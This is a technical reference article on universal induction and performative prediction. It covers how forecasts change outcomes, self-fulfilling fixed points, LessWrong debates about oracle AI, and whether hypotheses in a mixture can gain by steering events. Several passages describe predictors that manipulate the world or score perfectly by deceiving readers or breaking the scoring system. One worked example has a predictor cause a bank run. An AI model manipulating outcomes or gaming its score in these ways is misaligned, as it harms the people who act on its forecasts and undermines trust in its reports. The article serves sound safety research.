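# Self-referential prediction and manipulation of predictions in universal induction

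## What is universal induction, and what does it assume about the predictor's place in the world?

Universal induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, so it is also called Solomonoff induction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the weighted average of their predictions. No computer can carry it out in full, so researchers use it as an ideal to measure practical methods against. Its appeal rests on a theorem that if a program generates the data, the method eventually predicts them about as well as someone who knew the program from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this solves the philosophical problem of how to justify learning from experience.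 Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, disagrees.

Universal induction assumes that the predictor observes data and announces a probability for the next piece of data without affecting what that piece will be. This assumption holds for an astronomer forecasting an eclipse, but not for a central bank forecasting inflation, because people take the bank's forecast into account when they set prices.

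### Programs as hypotheses

The data are a string of bits, which is hardly a restriction, since anything a computer can store can be written as one. At each step the predictor sees the bits so far and gives a probability that the next one is a 1. A hypothesis is a program that does the same. It may give only probabilities of 0 or 1, like a program that prints a fixed sequence, or probabilities in between, like a program that models a biased coin.

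A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this by imagining a universal machine (a computer that can run any program) that reads bits from a fair coin. The chance that the flips produce one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. These starting weights are the universal prior.

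Write $\nu(x)$ for the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the whole string $x$, and $w_\nu$ for its weight. The mixture is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

and the announced probability of a 1 after $x$ is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Bayes' rule does the learning: when a bit arrives, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it had given to that bit, then rescale.

A toy version with three programs shows how the method works. Coin, 3 bits long, gives each bit probability one half. Ones, 5 bits long, always predicts a 1. Cycle, 8 bits long, predicts 110 repeating forever. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, or 32, 8 and 1 in units of 1/256. The observed data are 110110.

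| Bits seen | Coin | Ones | Cycle | Announced probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 8 | 1 | 61% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 68% |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 71% |
| 110 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| 1101 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 11011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 110110 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 83% |

Ones loses all its weight at the first 0. Coin is never ruled out, but its weight halves at every step because it gives each bit a probability of 1/2. Cycle keeps its full weight, and its share of the total rises from 1/41 to 2/3. A short program with vague predictions can therefore outweigh a longer, exact one at first, but the exact one has more weight once there is enough data.

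### Why the mixture does almost as well as its best program

Log loss, the usual score for such predictions, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 1 bit whatever the outcome. Over the six bits above, the mixture's total loss is about 4.8 bits, while Cycle alone would have had a loss of zero. That gap could never have exceeded $\log_2 41$, or about 5.4 bits, however long the sequence ran, because Cycle began with 1/41 of the total weight.

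The general fact behind this is dominance. Let $K(\nu)$ be the description length of a hypothesis, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then for every string $x$

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

since the mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and the right-hand side is one of the terms. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about loss: the mixture's total log loss on $x$ is at most that of $\nu$ plus $K(\nu)$ bits. Sterkenburg states the same bound for any set of starting weights, with minus the logarithm of the weight in place of $K$. The derivation uses no fact about where the data came from. It holds on every sequence whatsoever, which will matter shortly.

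Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data, with no randomness. That program's loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits over the whole infinite future. It can therefore give the true bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times. It can give the true bit a probability of one in a thousand or less at most 100 times, since each such error adds about 10 bits of loss. Rathmanner and Hutter give a version that sums how far the prediction for the true bit falls short of 1 at each step. For a 1,000-bit program, that sum is at most 693. If the true process is random, its own loss is not zero, and the bound limits how much more the mixture loses than the true process does. The predicted probabilities then converge to the true ones with probability 1.

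The error bound is very strong for a long enough sequence but can be empty for a short one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, nothing guarantees fewer than $m$ errors. A 1,000-bit bound therefore guarantees nothing to someone who cares only about the first 1,000 predictions. Actual performance is often much better. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence that repeats one complicated image, with a description length of about a million bits. The overall bound allows about a million errors, but after a single copy of the image, a second bound that takes account of the data already seen allows very few more. Still, a 1,000-bit bound limits only the total loss, which can come late as well as early.

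### Predicting by simulating a world

Cycle is just a pattern rule, but if the bits come from a camera, a short and accurate program may have to simulate the physical world that contains the camera and read off the bits it records. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) divides such programs into components. One gives the laws by which the simulated world changes from moment to moment, and another gives its starting conditions. A third, usually called the pointer, locates the observer and so picks out which data in that world are the observed sequence. Hutter also includes random noise and the limits of the observer's senses, but sets both aside at first. The program's relevant length is the combined length of all the components.

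Hutter roughly estimates how much information it takes to describe the laws of physics and to locate an observer. Known physics, written as an ordinary computer program, might fill ten pages, or about 20,000 bytes, and he guesses the shortest version is perhaps a tenth of that. Picking out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth from the Sun's eight planets 3 bits, and one person from seven billion 33 bits. Locating the observer takes about 111 bits in total, compared with well over ten thousand for the laws. Hutter calls such penalties tiny, which they are compared with the gain in predictive power from modern cosmology.

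A pointer of 111 bits divides a program's weight by $2^{111}$, a number with 34 digits. When two programs have laws of similar length and differ mainly in their pointers, the lengths of the pointers determine which program dominates the mixture. The 111 bits also only locate the person. The program still has to specify which way the camera faces, which electrical states count as a 1, and in what order to read them, and none of these is a natural quantity in physics. The pointer could be much shorter in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of an output channel in that world that consists of a single cell, sampled at a set frequency. Specifying this channel would take very few bits if the cell were near the starting point and the frequency were a round number.

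Simplifying the laws can make the pointer longer. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the laws of planetary motion, but the pointer must then convert the result into positions in the sky as seen from Earth. Hutter's extreme case is a "world" that consists of the binary numbers written end to end: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program prints this world, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But locating that record requires writing it out, so the pointer is as long as the data it was supposed to explain.

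### Short in which language?

All these description lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, or programming language. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translator program, so changing the machine changes each description length by at most the length of the translator. Theorists call this bound a constant and usually don't analyze it further.

The constant can be large. The length of a description depends on what the reader already has. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with *Hamlet*, which can be specified by its full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, or, for a reader who knows it by heart, its title. They also cite a result that, with a suitably chosen machine, a universal prior can assign any probabilities to the sequences of a given finite length.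 Rathmanner and Hutter accept that when the data are short, some machine will predict any given continuation. They propose putting existing knowledge, in the extreme all of science, before the data so that the data are never short. Sterkenburg is less reassured, noting that for any two universal predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The choice of universal machine matters little for the loss bound, because changing the machine changes only a constant in the bound. Comparisons between simulated worlds are more sensitive to it. If one world is favored over another because its pointer is a hundred bits shorter, a different machine could reverse the result, and there is no agreed way to decide which machine is right.

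### Why no computer can run it

One obstacle is the halting problem: no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. Finding the total weight of all programs that print the data so far would require knowing whether some short program, still running after a million years, will eventually print them too. A computer can only run more programs for longer, which gradually raises the total. The prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall as both grow. The predictions are therefore only "limit computable" (Kusum, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*), meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right value but can never tell how close it has come.

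A deeper obstacle comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's short version, a program runs any given computable predictor at each step and outputs a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, so it has a finite description length, but the predictor loses at least 1 bit on it at every step. So no computable predictor can have the guarantee that universal induction has. The same argument applies if the predictor has an oracle, a device that answers some question no computer can settle, because the sequence that defeats it is then computable with that oracle.

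Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, only an ideal. Others approximate that ideal. A comment under the post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes one approximation, cut-off induction, which considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. A computer can run it in principle, and a similar loss bound holds relative to every predictor within those limits.

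### When the data depend on the prediction

The loss bound guarantees only that the mixture predicts nearly as well as each of its hypotheses, so if they all predict badly, the mixture may too. Guaranteeing good predictions requires a further assumption, called realizability or the grain of truth, that the true process is among the hypotheses with positive weight.

For a predictor that only observes, assuming that the environment is computable seems mild. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the assumption on the ground that every physical system we know of is computable. They also show that it can be relaxed, because if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable environment, so does the universal one. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knows, does not share statisticians' computational limits.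 When the assumption fails, the universal predictor can miss even simple patterns. Kusum describes a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits may follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary universal predictor can fail to learn the repetition, although a version with its probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 does learn it.

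Suppose the predictor is part of the world it predicts, and a box reads each probability it announces and then emits whichever bit was assigned the lower probability. This rule is simple to state, and it physically implements Putnam's construction. The mixture loses at least 1 bit per round, so after a million rounds it has lost at least a million bits. The loss bound still holds, as it does on every sequence, but here it implies that the hypotheses also predict badly. A hypothesis with a description length of 1,000 bits can do at most 1,000 bits better than the mixture, so it must have lost at least 999,000 bits. Every hypothesis of moderate length has therefore done about as badly as assigning probability 1/2 to every bit, or worse, and none of them describes the box.

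The reason is that the sentence mentions the predictor. To reproduce the box's behaviour, a program would have to compute what the predictor is about to announce. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that programs in the mixture cannot do this, because the universal prior is uncomputable. The box in cut-off induction is computable, but a program that imitated it by running the whole predictor would exceed the time limit that the predictor sets for its hypotheses. The same difficulty arises for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal mixture. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, the mixture can be approximated from below but the agent cannot, which puts the grain of truth in doubt when one such agent's environment contains another.

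Some processes that read the predictions cause no trouble. A box that emits the *more* likely bit may well settle into an endless run of 1s, which a very short program can predict perfectly without containing a predictor. The guarantee may therefore hold or fail, depending on how the world responds to the predictions.

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether announcing a prediction changes what happens. Announcing a forecast affects inflation but not eclipses, depending on who reads it and how they respond. The second is whether a single hypothesis can benefit from this effect by pulling the announced average in a direction that makes its own predictions come true. This requires a world that responds to the forecast and a hypothesis with enough weight to move the average. The third is whether a hypothesis can be right for years and then go wrong. This requires no feedback,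 because a program can print the correct bits up to some date and different ones afterwards even if nobody reads the forecast.

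## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

Suppose a committee of three is about to vote on a proposal, and a newspaper publishes the probability that it will pass. The members have no firm views, so each independently votes yes with a probability equal to the published figure. If the newspaper prints 40%, the chance that at least two of them vote yes is 35.2%. If it prints 60%, the chance is 64.8%. The forecast could be wrong even if the newspaper's editors knew everything about the committee, because publishing it changes the probability that the proposal will pass.

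A response function describes this dependence. It takes the announced probability $p$ and gives the probability $f(p)$ that the outcome then actually has. For the committee,

$$f(p) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

where the first term covers exactly two yes votes and the second covers three. A forecast that is correct once announced satisfies $f(p) = p$, and such a value is a fixed point of $f$. The committee has three of them. Announcing 0 guarantees rejection, announcing 1 guarantees approval, and announcing 1/2 leaves the vote a coin toss. An eclipse has a flat response function, with the same value whatever anyone announces, so its only fixed point is the ordinary right answer.

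Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) collects examples. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. A navigation app's forecast can be partly self-defeating, because naming the fastest route may send enough drivers there to congest it. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help those students, and the forecasts look wrong if the help works.

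### Evidence from an experiment

People respond to predictions about themselves, even when no real prediction was made. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant may take two boxes or only the second. The first always holds \$1. The second holds \$3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The contents are settled before the choice, so taking both always pays a dollar more than taking only the second.

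In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the system had "predicted". The system followed a fixed policy of always predicting one box for 100 participants and two boxes for the other 101. Overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise came from the group always predicted to take two boxes, while the other group hardly changed. Participants in the first of these groups kept finding the second box empty, and more of them began to take the guaranteed dollar as well.

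Money probably explains much of this. A person who took only an empty box got nothing, while a person who took only a full one got \$3 and gave up only \$1. So the experiment shows that an unchanging forecast became more accurate because people adapted to its consequences, but not that people obey forecasts. The first study found an effect without any learning. In that study, 41% of participants took one box when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed that a random wheel had filled the box.

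### When is there a correct forecast to announce?

Even if people react to every published forecast, a correct one exists whenever their response is continuous and the predicted quantity stays within bounds. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave this answer in 1954, after the sociologist Robert Merton had written about self-fulfilling prophecies. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts their work.

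For a single probability, $f$ must have a fixed point if it has no jumps. The gap $f(p) - p$ can't be negative at $p = 0$, because $f(0)$ is a probability, and it can't be positive at $p = 1$, because $f(1)$ is at most 1. Without jumps, the gap must therefore equal zero at some $p$ from 0 to 1, which means $f(p) = p$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

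The result covers contrarian audiences too. If people do the opposite of what they read, so that $f(p) = 1 - p$, then a forecast of 50% is correct. The proof fails only when the response jumps. Take

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{if } p \ge 1/2. \end{cases}$$

This is the box from the previous section that emits whichever bit the predictor thought less likely, with a rule added for ties. Any forecast below one half makes the event certain, and any other forecast makes it impossible. There is no fixed point, so every forecast is self-defeating. (Reflective oracles, which come later, restore a consistent answer by randomising at the threshold.)

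If the gap changes sign at a jump, some forecast near that point is wrong by no more than about the size of the jump, so a small jump still allows a nearly accurate forecast. A vote share moves in steps because an election has a whole number of voters, but the steps are tiny when a million voters react at different thresholds. The box is hard to predict because its whole response happens at a single threshold.

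Replacing the jump with a steep slope restores the fixed point but may not help anyone find it. Let $f$ fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 as $p$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is correct, but a forecast of 0.501 gives an actual probability of 0.45. Correcting the forecast to 0.45 makes the event certain, and correcting it again to 1 makes the event impossible. From then on the corrected forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, and each is wrong by 1, the largest possible error.

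The 1954 theorem therefore proves less than it may seem to. Palacio-Vera points out that to compute the fixed point, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. He distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding traffic. When everyone imitates others and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even if a correct secret one doesn't, because the announcement determines what people expect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, considered richer settings and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

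### Following the data to a fixed point

Suppose the committee votes on many similar proposals, and the newspaper doesn't know that its forecasts affect the votes. It prints 40%, observes over many votes that about 35.2% of proposals pass, and prints that figure next. The new forecast lowers the pass rate to 28.4%. Further corrections give 19.7%, 10.1%, 2.8% and 0.2%, approaching zero. If the paper had started at 60%, it would have printed 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3% and so on towards 100%.

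Whether such corrections settle at a fixed point depends on the slope of $f$ there. A slope between −1 and 1 shrinks small errors, so a forecast that starts close enough converges to the fixed point. A steeper slope enlarges them. Here the slope is $6p - 6p^2$, which is 0 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and 1.5 at $p = 1/2$.

| Fixed point | Slope of $f$ | Forecasts that start nearby | Expected log loss |
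|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | move towards it | 0 bits |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | move away from it | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0 | move towards it | 0 bits |

This newspaper is a passive predictor, meaning that it treats outcomes as given and adjusts its forecast to fit them. Treutlein and Hudson make this idea precise in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A predictor that forecasts $p$ has no reason to revise if $p$ is the forecast that scores best when the outcome's probability is held at $f(p)$. For log loss, and for any other score that only an honest forecast optimizes when forecasts have no influence, this happens exactly at the fixed points, where $f(p) = p$.

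A passive predictor's starting point and early data determine which fixed point it reaches, regardless of how good or predictable that fixed point is. The effect would be strong for a newspaper that updated its forecast after every vote, since a few early approvals could raise the forecast, make further approvals likelier and push the forecast toward 1. Both of the committee's stable fixed points happen to have zero loss, but the newspaper never compared them with the middle one. A passive predictor may also never settle, as the steep response above showed.

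### Choosing the forecast with the lowest loss

A loss-minimising predictor knows $f$, works out the loss that each possible forecast would incur after the world had responded, and announces the forecast with the lowest. Its expected log loss is

$$L(p) = -f(p)\log_2 p - (1-f(p))\log_2(1-p).$$

In the committee example, the predictor would announce either 0 or 1. Both give a loss of zero, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them, even though the proposal passes in one case and fails in the other.

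Such a predictor usually does not announce a fixed point, meaning a probability that is correct once announced. Suppose an event's probability is 30% plus half of whatever probability is announced, so that $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. The only fixed point is 60%, where the expected loss is 0.97 bits. Announcing 82% makes the actual probability 71%, so the forecast is wrong by 11 percentage points, but the expected loss falls to its minimum of 0.92 bits.

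The slope of the loss shows why. At a fixed point, the slope of $L$ with respect to $p$ is $f'(p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. Moving the forecast slightly away from the true probability adds almost no loss by itself, because an accurate forecast sits at the flat bottom of the usual loss curve. But the move also shifts the outcome's probability, and an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is further from one half. The slope of $L$ is therefore zero only if the forecast has no local influence on the outcome or the fixed point is exactly one half.

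Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for a smooth random response function, under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. They also simulated 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes each, using a quadratic score instead of log loss. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and actual lists of probabilities, averaged 0.10. These were toy worlds with linear responses, so the figure shows only that the error needn't be negligible.

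Their example of a bank run shows what may be at stake. A newspaper announces the probability of a run, and depositors read it. The response function is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A passive predictor that starts at 59% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 61% drifts up to 90%. Now apply log loss. The 10% and 90% fixed points have the same expected loss, about 0.47 bits, so one might expect a loss-minimising predictor to be indifferent between them. But near 90% the depositors respond more strongly to the forecast, which leaves more room to reduce the loss by exaggerating. The best forecast of all is about 97%. It makes a run 94% likely and has an expected loss of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.43 for the best forecast at the low end. A predictor that cared only about its score would therefore cause the run.

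A different score can fix part of this problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that the standard scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a class of scores that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with two outcomes and a known limit on how steep $f$ can be, a score can be chosen to make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. Such a score must penalize errors at some probabilities far more than the same errors at others. No score achieves this accuracy with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the score would still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so a nearly honest predictor would still have a preference about what happens.

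### Armstrong's example

In 2019, the researcher Stuart Armstrong put both kinds of predictor into one simulation. The forecast $x$ is a number between −5 and 5 instead of a probability, and the outcome is a random number whose average and variance both depend on $x$. The loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. On average, it equals the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the variance of the outcome, which is fixed once $x$ is chosen.

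There are two fixed points, where the forecast equals the average outcome. At $x = -2$ the spread is 1, so the expected loss is 1. At $x = 4$ the spread is 4, so the expected loss is 16. The forecast −2.5 is not a fixed point, since it produces an outcome of −3. But that outcome has no spread, so the loss is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

Armstrong's passive predictor announced the average of all the outcomes it had seen. He ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of the runs it converged to 4, the worse of the two fixed points. In the rest it drifted down to the limit of −5 and stayed there, with a loss of 9. It never settled at −2, where the response is steep enough to push nearby forecasts away. Its loss was lower while it was still learning than after it had converged.

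Another version spent 1,000 turns trying the whole numbers from −5 to 5, then kept announcing whichever had the lowest average loss. Even this crude search for accuracy settled on a false forecast, −3, in about half the runs, and on −2 in the others. Both have an expected loss of 1, but −2 is a true forecast of a noisy outcome, while announcing −3 always leads to −4.

Armstrong then let the search try every tenth of a unit, 101 values in all. This made −2.5 available, but the predictor didn't choose that either. He had placed a narrow spot at 2.5 with a loss of zero, to represent a forecast that gets a perfect score by deceiving its reader or breaking the scoring system. The finer search found it and announced nothing else. (His fourth design predicts only what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.)

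Armstrong drew the curve to produce these results, so they aren't evidence of how common such curves are. But the example does show that accuracy can be a bad guide in both directions. The passive predictor was honest once it reached 4, but nearly useless. The searching predictor scored much better, partly by announcing false numbers.

### Which kind is universal induction?

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this in April 2011, under a post by a user called Karl, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* ("Oracle" here means an AI that only answers questions, not the mathematical device of the previous section.) Karl proposed building a fast approximation to universal induction and using it only to predict. One commenter agreed that a box which printed the exact probabilities from Solomonoff's formula would have no tendency to manipulate its operator, because it would only be evaluating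 a formula.

Another, roystgnr, replied that problems start when the box receives data that its own earlier predictions have influenced. A rule that predicts the next observation from past observations will then fail, because the observation also depends on the prediction. To be accurate again, the box would have to find a fixed point, a prediction that stays true after people hear it. He added that the builders would surely try to make the box as accurate as possible for the computing power it uses, and that an easy way to be accurate is for the world to become less variable.

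The first commenter accepted the point but suggested that the exact formula might not be affected, since no program in the mixture can compute it. But a program in the mixture could compute an approximation of the formula, so the approximation might come to predict its own effects. A third participant thought instead that universal induction was harmless because it does not optimise for a low error rate.

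The next year, *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser 2012), drawing on a draft by Daniel Dewey, made a more detailed case for the danger. It argued that a powerful enough predictor with enough data will give most of its weight to a model of the world that includes the predictor itself being asked the question it is answering. The probability it gives to a future event then depends on what that model implies would follow from the answer. Muehlhauser concluded that the predictor in effect selects predictions that make themselves accurate, and so has an implicit goal. One commenter questioned why an approximation to universal induction would favor accurate predictions over inaccurate ones. Another observed that the condition may have several solutions or none, and gave the step function above as a case with none.

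That second observation weakens Muehlhauser's conclusion considerably. His argument shows, at most, that a predictor which models itself must output a fixed point. In the committee example, 0, 1/2 and 1 are all fixed points, and the argument doesn't show that the predictor would avoid the one with the highest loss. To prefer predictable outcomes, the predictor would also have to compare possible forecasts by the scores they would receive. The forum debate tended to conflate the ability to model one's own influence with the separate ability to exploit it.

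The formula for universal induction has no such step. Bayes' rule reweights the programs by what happened, and nothing in the formula depends on what would have happened after a different announcement. The third participant was right about this, and the exact formula belongs with the passive predictors. It therefore has no aim, but "harmless" is too strong, because a passive predictor that starts on the wrong side of 60% in the bank example still causes a run.

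Whether an approximation to universal induction is a passive predictor depends less on its computability than on how people find it. Running all short programs for a limited time and averaging their predictions gives another passive predictor, but searching for the most accurate program may not. Karl proposed a search of this kind, although he meant to score candidates on how well they predicted the outputs of other programs, which don't depend on anyone's predictions. The risk arises when candidates are scored on events that their predictions can influence. Treutlein and Hudson describe a search over learning methods that keeps whichever method accumulates the least loss while its forecasts are influencing events. Such a search favours methods that exploit their influence, even if each method, taken alone, is supposed only to fit its data.

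Historical data can't be used to tell whether a search has found a passive predictor or a loss-minimising one. The post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that judging a question-answering system by its accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. That incentive has no effect on historical data, because no forecast can change what has already happened. Since $f$ is flat there, the two kinds of predictor would announce the same probabilities if they had the same knowledge. Their forecasts differ only once people start to act on them.

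## Can one hypothesis in the mixture change outcomes in its own favour?

Universal induction's prediction is an average of the predictions of every hypothesis in the mixture, weighted by each hypothesis's current weight. If people act on this prediction, each hypothesis has some influence over the outcome that determines its next weight. Bayes' rule raises the weight of any hypothesis that gave the outcome a higher probability than the average did, even if that hypothesis's prediction helped bring the outcome about.

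The size of this influence is easy to work out. Suppose a hypothesis with weight $w$ changes its prediction by $d$ while the others stay where they are. The announced probability then changes by $wd$, and the actual probability of the outcome changes by about

$$f'(p)\,w\,d,$$

where $f'(p)$ is the slope of the response function at the announced probability $p$. This is the hypothesis's leverage. At a weight of 10% and a slope of 1.5, a hypothesis that raises its prediction by 20 percentage points raises the announced probability by 2 points and the actual one by 3. Nobody has leverage over an eclipse, because the slope is zero.

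The weights add up to 1, so adding hypotheses to a mixture divides the same total leverage into smaller shares. The total influence of a group of separate forecasters has no such limit. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study several forecasters of one outcome, each with a fixed influence analogous to a hedge fund's capital. In their model, outcomes move against the forecasts, and each forecaster keeps adjusting its own model to the results. They prove that enough total influence can make the system chaotic however slowly the forecasters adjust, so that tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

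### When does influence pay?

Having leverage isn't the same as profiting from it. When the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of a hypothesis that predicted $p_i$ by $p_i/p$. When it doesn't, the factor is $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$. The event has actual probability $f(p)$, so the expected change in the logarithm of the weight is

$$f(p)\log_2\frac{p_i}{p} + (1-f(p))\log_2\frac{1-p_i}{1-p} = \mathrm{KL}(f(p)\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(f(p)\,\|\,p_i).$$

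The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from announcing $b$ instead of the actual probability $a$. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Announcing 60% for a fair coin adds an expected loss of about 0.03 bits per toss, and announcing 90% adds 0.74. The formula subtracts the hypothesis's error from the mixture's error, so the hypothesis gains on average only if its prediction is closer to the actual probability than the mixture's is.

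Gamblers have long used the same formula. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) gives it for a gambler who bets all their money on a horse race. At fair odds, the expected growth in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth is the bookmaker's error minus the gambler's, both measured by KL divergence.

The parallel extends to a whole market. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) considers bettors who each stake whatever makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run. The market price is then the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, and each result redistributes wealth exactly as Bayes' rule would. In a simulated market of 100 such bettors, the price closely tracked how often the event had occurred. No bettor changed their beliefs, so all the learning came from money passing to the more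 accurate bettors. But these bettors ignore any effect they have on the price, and the simulated event does not respond to the price. If it did, a wealthy bettor could change the result by moving the price.

We can test this with the committee from the previous section, whose members vote yes with the published probability. This illustration was made for this reference and is not a published result. A forecast of 50% is a fixed point, where the slope of the response is 1.5. Suppose every hypothesis predicts 50% except one, which predicts 60%.

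| Weight of the 60% hypothesis | Announced | Actual | Hypothesis is wrong by | Mixture is wrong by | Expected change in log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 51.5% | 8.5 points | 0.5 points | −0.021 bits |
| 50% | 55% | 57.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | about 0 |
| 80% | 58% | 61.9% | 1.9 points | 3.9 points | +0.003 bits |

At a weight of 10%, the hypothesis moves the vote a little and ends up worse off. At 80%, it moves the actual probability most of the way to its own prediction and even past it, while the announced average lags behind.

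The break-even weight follows from the slope. Near a fixed point $p^*$ with slope $s$, a hypothesis that predicts $p^*+d$ moves the announced probability to $p^*+wd$ and the actual one to about $p^*+swd$. The mixture is then wrong by $(s-1)wd$ and the hypothesis by $(1-sw)d$. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so the hypothesis gains when its own error is the smaller in size. If $s$ is greater than 1, that happens when

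$$w > \frac{1}{2s-1}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $s=1.5$ and 1/19, or about 0.05, for $s=10$. If $s$ is 1 or less, which includes every case where people do the opposite of what they read, no weight below 1 is enough. A lone hypothesis can gain from a small deviation only if the outcome moves in the same direction as the forecast and by a larger amount.

### Leverage has to be earned first

A program of 1,000 bits starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, so it has practically no leverage at first. Even at a slope of 10, it needs a weight of 5%, and to reach that it must beat the mixture by about 996 bits of log loss. It has to gain those bits by predicting well, because it has too little leverage to gain them by moving outcomes.

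Otherwise, the hypothesis has to be lucky. As long as the announced probabilities are correct, the chance that luck ever multiplies a hypothesis's weight by $M$ is at most $1/M$. This rules out luck for the 1,000-bit program but not for a competitor that starts with a few percent of the weight. Suppose the mixture for the committee contains only two programs with equal weight, one that always predicts 90% and one that always predicts 10%. The announced probability is 50%, the first vote is a coin toss, and both programs are badly wrong. If the proposal passes, the optimistic program has 90% of the weight, the announced probability rises to 82%, and the actual probability becomes 91%, so one lucky vote has made the optimistic program almost exactly right. If the proposal fails, the same happens to the pessimistic program.

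The loss bound also limits how much a hypothesis can gain on the mixture. Once a hypothesis has weight $w$, its total loss from then on can be at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits lower than the mixture's. This limit is about 4.3 bits at the 5% threshold and 1 bit at weight 1/2, so a hypothesis has less left to gain as its weight and influence grow.

### Gaining by making rivals wrong

The expected gain has two terms, and so far the hypothesis has gained by keeping the second term, its own error, small. It can also gain by making the first term, the mixture's error, larger. The researcher Abram Demski based an argument on this possibility in a LessWrong post. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses with one another, so a hypothesis can gain weight from a change that makes prediction harder for all of them, provided that its own predictions worsen less than the others'.

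Most work on competing forecasters leaves this out. In the two definitions of a stable group of forecasters that Kehrenberg and colleagues report, each forecaster minimises its own loss, and so would welcome a more predictable world even if its rivals benefited too. (Competition for relative standing need not be harmful. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions zero-sum contests whose scoring rules reward honest forecasts.)

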